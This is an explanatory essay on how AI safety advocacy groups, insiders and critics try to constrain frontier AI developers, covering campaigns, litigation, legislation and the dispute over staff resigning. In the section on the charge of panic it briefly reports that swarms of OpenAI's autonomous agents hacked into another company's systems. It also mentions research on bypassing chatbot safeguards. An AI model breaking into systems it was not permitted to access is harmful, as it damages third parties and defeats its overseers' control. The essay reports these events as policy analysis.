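# AI safety advocacy groups as an outside check on AI developers

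## The groups, and how outsiders can press on a company

AI safety advocacy groups are outside organisations that try to change what AI companies do or what the law requires of them. They mainly target the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, and SpaceXSI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. The groups write open letters, grade companies, picket offices, lobby legislatures, bring lawsuits and campaign in elections. Most believe that competition pushes developers to release powerful systems before anyone can make them safe, though they disagree about which dangers matter most and what to ask for. People who take those dangers equally seriously disagree about whether the groups work as an independent check on the developers.

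Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the field's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute, in 2000 to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans. According to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it turned to the dangers of such systems in 2005. They describe the movement that grew up around it as elite-led and technically minded, unlike the mass movements for animal welfare or the climate. They also distinguish it from the AI ethics movement, whose members worked on bias, surveillance and lost jobs and often found talk of extinction speculative. The two movements remain divided, but some of the newest coalitions include members of both.

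### Who the groups are

Some groups combine research with public campaigns. The physicist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others started the Future of Life Institute in 2014. It makes grants and holds conferences. It also wrote the best-known open letter on AI safety, the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. Its staff do technical work, including a study with Carnegie Mellon University of automated ways to bypass chatbots' safeguards. The center also published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

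A watchdog checks whether companies keep their promises or obey the law, and publishes what it finds. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, does this for developers' safety policies. Many of those policies are voluntary commitments that no law enforces, so bad publicity may be the only penalty for breaking one.

Some groups press AI companies through public protest. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 to demand a pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, at least until someone knows how to build them safely. Stop AI, a smaller group in the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

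Policy lobbies mainly try to influence legislators. Encode grew out of student activism. The Alliance for Secure AI opened in Washington in 2025, led by Brendan Steinhauser, an early organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement. It began by running advertisements with different messages for different political audiences.

Consumer and child-safety groups worked on other industries before AI, and they can object to a product without taking a view on the risk of human extinction from AI. Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, demanded in November 2025 that OpenAI withdraw its video generator Sora 2 from public release. Heat Initiative campaigns against technology companies over harm to children, and Common Sense Media rates films, apps and now AI products for parents.

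These labels describe a group's main activity, but many groups do several things. The Center for AI Safety has a lobbying arm that sponsored a California bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen and Heat Initiative are now jointly suing five developers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, shares many of the advocacy groups' worries, but unlike them it cannot do its work without the companies' cooperation. It takes no funding from AI companies, but it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and free use of them. This access requires secrecy, and METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they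 refer to it by codename. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that any future auditing would depend partly on companies' willingness to grant access, and that it did not intend to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

METR describes its work as measurement and assessment, with no protests, lawsuits or election campaigns. It also gives policy advice, and in March 2025 it answered a White House request for views on AI policy. Campaigners use its findings. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) traced a surge of fear about imminent catastrophe to that report.

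### What counts as a constraint

A developer is constrained when outside pressure leads it to change its conduct in a way that it would not have otherwise, and it gives something up by doing so. A group can win headlines, meetings and polite replies without changing anything a developer does. Deciding whether an episode counts as a constraint requires knowing what the group demanded, what the company did, what the company gave up by doing it, and what it would have done anyway.

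An episode can fail on any of these questions. A company that hears a demand for a pause may respond with a research grant. It may also promise exactly what the group asked for and lose nothing until the promise forbids something profitable. The hardest question is what would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe the same company without the pressure. The evidence has to come from timing, internal documents, what the company's leaders said before the campaign began, and whether rivals under less pressure made the same change. Groups have a motive to claim credit and companies have a motive to deny it, so neither side's account can settle the matter alone.

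Events at Anthropic in autumn 2026 show how the test works. Campaigners had been asking developers to stop or slow down since 2023. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with an essay supporting an industry-wide slowdown. By November, Amodei was comparing the company to a driver who could go at 200 miles per hour but chose 90, using the difference to build more carefully, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

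The demand is clear enough, but what the company did is less clear. METR had found that development was accelerating, though Anthropic may still have deliberately kept it from accelerating further. The cost would be whatever Anthropic could have earned by going faster, which is hard for an outsider to estimate. Anthropic might also have acted the same way without outside pressure, since its founders had left OpenAI to put more weight on safety and the immediate prompt for the essay came from an employee. Outside groups may have helped create the climate in which Coxon and Amodei wrote, but this evidence does not establish that they constrained the company.

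### The channels of pressure

A group usually starts by uncovering a fact, or by getting a rule that forces companies to disclose it, and then takes it to someone with power over the company. xAI has argued that consumers have no real interest in knowing what data AI companies train their models on. *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public’s Right to Know*, a press release reposted by 01net, announced a court brief from a coalition that disagrees, with a supporting statement from Adam Billen of Encode. Disclosure of this kind puts little pressure on a developer by itself. Its effect depends on what employees, buyers, judges or officials do with the information.

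Bad publicity can cost a company money by damaging its reputation. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It said customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts. The Pentagon, not an advocacy group, started that dispute, so the warning shows only that Anthropic thinks harm to its reputation could reduce its revenue. Before the prospectus came out, CNBC's sources also expected it to present the public's antipathy to AI as a "key risk factor", according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*.

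Developers also depend on a small pool of skilled people whom rivals want to hire. A campaign can persuade recruits to turn down an offer, or persuade staff to press their managers, speak publicly or leave. At a protest in San Francisco in May 2024, one PauseAI sign read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience". By October 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Managers fear losing people the company cannot quickly replace, and fear what those people might say when they leave.

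Customers can easily switch chatbots, but a boycott needs a great many to switch at once, so a single large buyer is a more practical target. In August 2025 Public Citizen and its allies urged the White House budget office to block federal agencies from adopting Grok, xAI's chatbot. That request apparently failed, because in October Public Citizen asked again, this time for a suspension of federal use, and cited breaches of the government's standards on accuracy and bias.

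Investors supply the money for computing power and could in principle attach conditions to it. In October 2026, SOC Investment Group, which addresses pension funds and other shareholders, asked three banks to postpone Anthropic's share sale, in letters listed in its *Artificial Intelligence*. Trading still began on 19 November, at a value of more than $1 trillion. *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (Choe, 2026) explained that buyers of those shares get less control than usual, because the company weighs their interests against a stated duty to humanity's long-term benefit and has set up a trust to that end. This weakens shareholders who want more caution as much as those who want less. Shareholders may well want less caution. ABC News described them as a source of pressure for profit, and in November SOC Investment Group filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and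 Oracle asking what return the companies earn on AI spending, without making any demand about safety.

Unlike these other methods, legislation can bind every competitor at once. A group drafts or backs a bill, finds a sponsor, supplies witnesses and evidence, and tries to preserve the bill's provisions while companies lobby to weaken them. If the bill passes, someone still has to enforce it. In November 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, California proposals included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, while a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum for AI rules. Groups also fight measures they oppose, above all preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy organisation critical of the industry, credits "public outcry" for the Senate's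 99–1 vote in 2025 against a ten-year block on state AI laws.

The fourth question of the test is especially relevant to legislation, because developers now ask for some of it. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found many "urgent" calls for regulation without clear rules. A statute that only requires what these companies already do or want constrains none of them, though it may still bind a rival that wanted no rule.

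In court, a group needs to persuade only a judge or jury, but it must first show that it has a right to sue and that the company broke an existing law. It can seek damages for past conduct or an injunction ordering the company to do or stop doing something. According to the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law, a lawsuit over a death that followed use of ChatGPT seeks both from OpenAI, on the claim that it rushed a model to market without meaningful safety testing. Even when the plaintiff loses, litigation can make internal documents public, and groups can use these to press the company through other channels. State officials have wider powers to sue than private groups do, and Florida's attorney general used these powers in a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some groups therefore write to attorneys general instead of suing. In September 2025, Public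 Citizen asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject OpenAI's plan for its nonprofit parent.

Elections put pressure on companies less directly. Groups endorse candidates, pay for advertising and try to raise the salience of AI, which is how much the issue matters to voters compared with other issues, not what they think of it. A legislator who expects voters to punish inaction may support a bill before the election, so a campaign can have an effect even where its candidate loses. But legislators still have to pass a law, and that law has to change what a company does. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, noted that the November 2026 lawsuit came just after midterm elections in which Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, regained control of Congress.

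### When a company yields

The channels have a common logic, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Let *p* be the chance that pressure causes a loss, *L* the size of the loss, and *C* the cost of the concession that would make the pressure stop. A company that cares only about money yields when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Pressure strong enough to win disclosure or an extra round of testing can be far too weak to win a pause. In an invented example, a campaign creates a 5% chance that a developer will lose a $1 billion contract, an expected loss of $50 million. The company should agree to publish detailed safety tests if doing so would cost $20 million, but it should refuse a pause in training that would cost $10 billion, 200 times the expected loss. Even the certain loss of the contract would cost it $9 billion less than the pause. At a 5% chance, the threatened loss would have to exceed $200 billion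 to justify pausing.

The calculation assumes that yielding removes the whole threat. If other groups continued to press their own demands, publishing the tests might lower the chance of losing the contract only from 5% to 4%. The concession would then be worth $10 million to the company, less than the $20 million it would cost, so the company would refuse. A movement whose members make many different demands faces this problem because no member can promise that the others will stop.

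The company can also lobby instead of conceding. If $5 million of lobbying cut the chance of the loss to 1%, the expected cost would be $15 million, made up of the $5 million for lobbying and an expected loss of $10 million. That is less than the $20 million concession, so the campaign would have led to more lobbying and no safety tests.

A concession costs a company more if its rivals do not make it too. Imagine that $9 billion of the $10 billion cost of a pause is business lost to developers who keep training. A law that stopped all of them would cut the cost to $1 billion. An executive can therefore sincerely favour a general slowdown while refusing to slow down alone, and groups with the largest demands have good reason to take them to governments. Once a legislature or court acts, the company must decide whether to obey rather than whether to grant a favour, and it faces a penalty for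 disobeying instead of a lost contract.

This account leaves out two more things, with opposite effects. First, some people at these companies share the campaigners' fears, and a good argument or a respected colleague's resignation may move them when money would not. Second, a company counts only its own losses, which cannot exceed what it is worth. A catastrophe could cost the public far more, and Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. A developer could therefore weigh every threat to its own finances correctly and still take more risk than the public would accept.

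### Main events, 2000–2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| March 2014 | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others found the Future of Life Institute |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause |
| May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk; PauseAI holds its first protest |
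| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models |
| July 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 against a ten-year block on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks |
| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans |
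| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and publicly criticises its safety practices and OpenAI's |
| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win control of both houses of Congress |
| 12 November 2026 | Four advocacy groups sue five developers to stop new models |

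## Pressure from outside or influence from within

People who are equally afraid of AI still disagree about where they can do the most good. Those who favour the outside approach rely on public pressure, protest, lawsuits and election campaigns. Those who favour the inside approach work at developers, advise them or cooperate with officials. Most people on each side see some use in the other's work, but they disagree about which approach deserves more people and money, and about whether one damages the other.

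### The case for outside pressure

Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. Antonin (2026) reports in *Good people refuse to do bad things* that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, called its safety work sincere but said that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". The same month, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution, and instead say they are locked in a race.

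Staff who want more caution can argue for it, but managers can overrule them. In October 2026 New York Magazine published interviews with eight people who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese account of the interviews, reports that employees described leaders who listened carefully, promised to change and then did not act. A company may also require departing staff to promise not to criticise it if they want to keep shares they have already earned. Interviews with eight people who left cannot show how often managers give way, because staff who won their arguments had less reason to leave.

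Safety work inside a company may even help it race toward more powerful AI. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers select strongly against research that does not bring superintelligence closer. Its example is interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, which could also help engineers make models more efficient. A reputation for safety also helps a company hire. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, moved to Anthropic in May 2024, Fortune (2024) named Anthropic as the main beneficiary of engineers' reluctance to work for reckless companies. Critics worry about safetywashing, the practice of presenting ordinary or commercial work as safety work to gain trust.

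An outside group has no shares or promotions at stake, and it can keep objecting after management has made a decision. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, came to AI from environmental policy and concluded that campaigners should neither trust an industry nor let it set the narrative. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, he complained that some safety advocates still sort AI companies into good and bad when all are in the same race.

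Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, argued for a mass movement in a 2025 report. It described most AI advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that social movements suit a technology that changes fast, unpredictably and in many areas of life at once, and that a movement could press companies and officials for the caution the public already wants. There is some evidence that the public wants caution. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, 72% of British respondents said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Those respondents would not necessarily join a protest, however.

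Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, took the climate movement as her model. Its members buy shares in energy companies to influence them, campaign locally or try to elect green candidates. They quarrel about tactics but agree on slowing and reversing global heating. People with grievances about AI have no such common aim. Transformer gave the examples of Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, residents opposing a data centre and researchers writing about the singularity. Rogers thought regular meetings between the groups might produce a shared goal, though she was unsure they would ever agree on one.

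Supporters of the outside approach also think the field has hired too many researchers and too few advocates. Jason Green-Lowe, who led a Washington lobbying group called the Center for AI Policy, estimated in 2025 that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and argued that advocates should outnumber researchers. The ratio does not by itself show that another advocate would achieve more than another researcher. Advocates need someone to work out what they should ask for, and campaigns against companies have struggled with this.

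### The comparison with farm-animal campaigns

The most encouraging precedent for pressing companies directly comes from animal welfare. Lewis Bollard, who directs grants at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of this work, reported that advocates had won about 3,000 new corporate policies in ten years. Between 2015 and 2018, they obtained pledges to stop using eggs from caged hens from almost all the largest American and European retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies. Almost 1,000 companies, 88% of those whose deadline had passed, had kept their pledges. A funder has reason to present its grants favourably, but completed changes are much better evidence that advocates constrained companies than pledges alone would be.

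The campaigners divided the work. Groups such as Compassion in World Farming advised companies and negotiated with them, while groups such as The Humane League were willing to use petitions, protests and bad publicity against companies that refused. When people in AI safety took up the comparison in 2023, they saw credible experts at one end of their field and a few tiny protest groups at the other. They wanted organisations in between, with full-time staff who would target particular companies, make specific demands and keep up the pressure until they won.

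A former Humane League campaigner who was exploring corporate campaigns on AI doubted that the method would transfer. A food company can change its egg supplier within months and pay a low double-digit percentage more for one ingredient. A moderately sized campaign can cost the company more than that, so it gives in. An AI developer that slows down may lose its place in an industry it expects to transform the economy, and nobody can set an upper limit on that loss. Even Google, with more than 90% of the search market, treated it as an emergency when Microsoft added a chatbot to its rival search engine.

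Demands that cost companies little money are easier to win, but they also have to be precise. The animal campaigners had another advantage here, because they could ask a company to meet an existing written standard for cage-free eggs. When they wanted slower-growing chickens but did not yet know which breeds were best, they asked companies to adopt whichever breeds a named certifier later approved. AI campaigners in 2023 had no equivalent certifier and no agreed set of tests, so a developer's promise to take safety seriously could be too vague to break.

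Choosing a different target might also help. Research on American anti-abortion campaigns suggested that boycotting all of one company's products may disrupt supply more than boycotting one product from every company that makes it. By that reasoning, Microsoft may be more vulnerable to a boycott than a specialist like OpenAI, because it has many other products to protect.

### The case for influence from within

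Insiders can point to specific results. Transformer listed President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required more openness from developers, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired technical staff from leading companies and became a model for similar bodies abroad. Safety advocates working within regulatory bodies championed the parts of the EU's AI Act on transparency and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. To write such rules, a person has to know how developers test their systems and have the trust of the officials in charge, and protesting outside provides neither.

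These gains proved fragile. President Trump rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Outsiders can fairly reply that rules won quietly have few defenders when the government changes. Gains inside OpenAI were fragile too. Transformer credits safety researchers with obtaining large amounts of computing power for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their makers intend. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the team Leike co-led. Leike resigned ten months later, saying the team had sometimes struggled to get enough.

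Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in September 2025 that safety advocates should not build a popular movement. He expected "reductive overtones" to capture it and "untractable or misguided proposals" to confuse the policy debate. He also thought it would associate reasonable organisations with protesters whom officials regard as cranks. In his view, organisers attract large numbers by welcoming people with other complaints about AI, and then cannot control what those people ask for. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety, gave the example of data centres' water use, where safety advocates and broader opponents of AI disagree about the facts.

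Rogers replied that specialists underestimate how well the public can follow a complicated subject, though she thought the fear of political polarisation more reasonable. De Simone shares that fear. Climate change became a partisan issue in the United States, and he wants to prevent the same happening to AI "at all costs". Few people had joined AI protests when Leicht wrote, so he was predicting what a large movement would do.

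Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against slavery, in which parliamentarians and lawyers lobbied legislators while popular support grew around them. The example suggests that insiders can keep a workable demand at the centre of a mass campaign. But the campaign took 20 years from the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 to the ban on the slave trade, and about three more decades to end slavery itself, which is too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

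Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the AI safety community as a whole is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises large sums, places people in governments and companies, favours people who share its beliefs for jobs and grants, and tries to keep dangerous research and models from being released. Ngo thought this tendency was stronger than in most advocacy groups because the community's members feel unusual urgency and doubt that others will act in time. Outsiders cannot check the members' motives, so when they see a small group gaining control, they resist it. He attributed hostile press coverage, attacks on billionaire funding and the movement for unrestricted open-source AI partly to this reaction. He expected these struggles to become fiercer as more people realised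 how valuable control of AI was.

This argument applies to insiders at least as much as to the activists they sometimes use it against, because several of the activities on Ngo's list are part of the inside approach. He recommended informing the public, building safeguards against concentrated power, and caring more about whether decision-makers were competent than whether they already shared the community's fears. A campaign that openly persuades voters fits that advice better than a network of sympathetic officials.

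### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

The disagreement is sharpest over jobs at the frontier developers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks, but argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that a responsible company must build advanced AI before China or a careless rival does, since in his view no country or company is prepared to build such systems safely. Bengio has a stake in the answer, because he asked readers to consider work like that of LawZero, the nonprofit he founded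 in 2025 to build safer AI. LawZero had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany and needed staff.

Joe Carlsmith had answered most of these points in November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying the risk that AI might seize power, was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He thought Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also denied that this question settled whether he should work there, because a person can do good work at a harmful institution. To those who would rather restrain AI development from outside, he replied that a pause only provides time, which someone has to use to learn how to make AI safe. A developer can also help bring about restraint by sharing credible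 evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

Carlsmith was more open about the personal risks than most critics are. He agreed that Anthropic already employed too much of the field's talent and that he was adding to the problem. He had negotiated the right to publish without approval on anything except his work there, but still expected informal pressure. He planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave, but worried that his colleagues and his shares in the company might change his mind for bad reasons. This risk is the hardest to guard against, because someone whose judgement has shifted is poorly placed to notice the change.

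Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, disputes the idea that AI companies would all slow down if the others did. He thinks many rivals do not believe in the risks and would welcome Anthropic's departure because it would make it easier for them to win and to recruit. A company that stays at the frontier can develop safety measures cheap enough for those rivals to adopt. This argument supports having a careful company in the race, but it does not show that a particular employee makes that company more careful.

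Employees can stay at a company and still speak publicly about its risks. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon's warning and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. But Hubinger said this in reply to a resignation. Some participants in an online debate that week suggested that staff stay but refuse harmful work until the company dismissed them. A dismissal on those grounds would embarrass managers. Others answered that managers would sideline objectors and wait for a better excuse to dismiss them, and that the public understands a resignation much more easily than a private refusal.

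*Against SURA* (2026) is the fullest argument against telling staff to quit, and its author, the widely read blogger Scott Alexander, does not work at a developer. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies, employees and countries should stop whether or not others do. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be in the lead. They would agree to stop together shortly before superintelligence, use their lead over less careful rivals to do alignment research, and release a system at the last moment before those rivals caught up. Resignations would weaken this fallback because the leading companies would have fewer people who cared about safety.

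The trade-off can be written down. Let *a* be the chance of a global pause, *s* the chance of avoiding catastrophe with a pause, and *r* the chance of avoiding it if the race continues. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

Suppose *a* is 10%, *s* is 90% and *r* is 50%, which makes the total 54%. A wave of resignations that raised *a* to 12% would do good overall only if *r* stayed above about 49.1%, and losing many of the best safety researchers could easily lower *r* by more than that. If *r* is instead only 10%, the total starts at 18%, and the same resignations would do good overall as long as *r* stayed above about 8.2%. They could reduce the chance of surviving a race by almost a fifth and still be worthwhile. People who expect a race to end badly therefore have far more reason to quit.

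Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepted that a global pause was unlikely and that the fallback mattered, but doubted that resignations would damage the fallback. He thought that most of the disputed actions help both plans, though by different amounts, and that reasonable calls to stop would probably improve even the fallback's chances. If he is right, *a* and *r* rise together, so there is no trade-off between them.

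The fallback also requires a company to stop while it is in the lead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that the plan amounts in practice to racing, since it tells people who trust their own motives to build dangerous AI as fast as they can. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander accepts some risk that the companies would fail to pause. The companies may also have little time for a pause. Alexander's examples involve leads of two or six months, but in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expected Anthropic's lead to be less than one month.

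In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argued that Alexander had attacked too crude a version of stopping. A developer could halt work on more capable models on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and existing products, and resume training if its rivals did not follow. Such a pause would set the developer back far less than a permanent one and keep the safety team together. Employees could design the pause while campaigners pressed rivals to join it.

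### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board provided an unusually clear test of influence from within. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

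The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

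Those who favour outside pressure see this as strong evidence for their view. A safety researcher is unlikely to hold more formal power over a developer than those directors did, and their attempt to use it failed within a week. Toner and McCauley concluded in 2024 that companies cannot reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

A law firm's review for the new board, however, found that the directors had removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because they were concerned about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so their loss of trust was connected to safety. The directors also gave employees almost no reasons for their decision, which left Altman's supporters free to supply their own.

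Defenders of the inside approach can argue instead that the staff decided the outcome. If 700 employees can restore a chief executive by threatening to leave, their beliefs matter a great deal. But this also counts against any plan that relies on a small safety team, because most of its colleagues may have joined for other reasons and may hold valuable shares.

The board's failure also shows a weakness in the case for outside pressure. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held no shares in OpenAI, so they had the financial independence that campaigners value. They lost because everyone they were trying to govern could leave for Microsoft. Employees could not avoid a law by changing employers if it covered every developer, but this is a better argument for legislation than for outside pressure in general.

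### What each view predicts

If the outside view is correct, we would expect developers to make costly changes when someone outside can punish them, and rarely otherwise. Concessions that staff win would probably lapse once they become expensive. A developer with many safety-minded employees would probably behave much like one with few when a rival is about to overtake it.

If the inside view is correct, the most burdensome precautions should appear first at the developers with the most safety-minded staff, before campaigners demand them, and rivals should then copy them. CA23 criticises Anthropic's strategy but thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices in this way. Leicht's argument also implies that as protest grows, protesters will increasingly make unrelated or unworkable demands and officials will become warier of moderate groups. Ngo's argument implies that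 organised opposition will grow as the safety community gains money and influence, whichever approach the community takes.

Both kinds of pressure will often be present at once, as they were in the farm-animal campaigns, making it hard to tell how much each contributed. Cases in which one kind failed before the other succeeded are more revealing. Staff may have asked for a change for years and obtained it only when a lawsuit or a bill appeared, or a company may have ignored a long public campaign and given in when its own researchers threatened to leave.

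## The case against the safety groups

People who disagree about whether to pressure AI developers from inside or outside agree that advanced AI needs restraining. The safety groups also face opponents who reject their account of the danger, their priorities or their remedies. Technology investors think the groups want too much regulation, while many scholars of AI ethics want strict rules aimed at different harms.

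### The charge of panic

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the industry's case in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. As SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, he called the fear of AI a "moral panic" and divided those who promote it into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from American Prohibition, when Baptists supported the alcohol ban out of conviction and bootleggers made money from it. Andreessen also asked what evidence could prove the sincere believers wrong, and how anyone would know that danger was close. In a manifesto that October, he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI would have prevented, and he called those deaths "a form of murder".

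Delay does have drawbacks, and the dispute is over its benefits. In a hypothetical case, a delay holds back medical advances that would have saved 500,000 people. If it also cut the chance of human extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, on average. The delay is worthwhile on those figures, but nobody can measure such a small change in extinction risk. Because a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any harm, Andreessen's question about evidence is a good one.

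David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has argued that the evidence for an AI catastrophe is missing. In August 2025, he wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). In June 2026, he compared AI to climate change, describing an "imminent catastrophe" with "very little evidence to support it", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. But he accepted that Anthropic's Mythos model was comparable to a cyber weapon.

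A month later, swarms of OpenAI's autonomous agents hacked into another company's systems. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, gives this as one reason for the public's grim mood. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but safety groups had predicted this sort of event, and Sacks's description of models as passive and heavily supervised had made it sound unlikely. In September Sacks was still telling reporters "I think this is becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

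Sacks also fears that regulation would give China the lead. He put the American lead at six to nine months, and warned against an agency modelled on the FDA, which must approve new medicines before companies can sell them. A rule's effect on that lead depends on what the rule delays. A 30-day official review of every new model would delay each release by a month, but if the developer kept training its next model in the meantime, the delays would not add up and research would continue at the same speed. A six-month halt in training could use up the whole lead unless China halted too. The argument is therefore much stronger against a pause than against testing or disclosure.

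Sacks has said that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that many industries do well under safety rules. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen's own firm, gave an example that partly supports Kahn. He wrote that inconsistent state and federal rules held back early American aviation, and that the lack of coherent oversight also delayed safety improvements. This is a reason to want one clear set of rules, which could still be strict.

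Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", backed by $1 billion from donors, had manufactured public distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations and traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Her total included money for studying or reducing the risk from AI as well as publicising it, so much of it did not pay for persuasion.

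Sacks cited polling as evidence that the money had changed opinion, with 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans saying AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in many other ways, including press freedom and recent economic growth, so the gap cannot show what caused it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If donors had changed American opinion, they would presumably have wanted the public to share their own fear of extinction.

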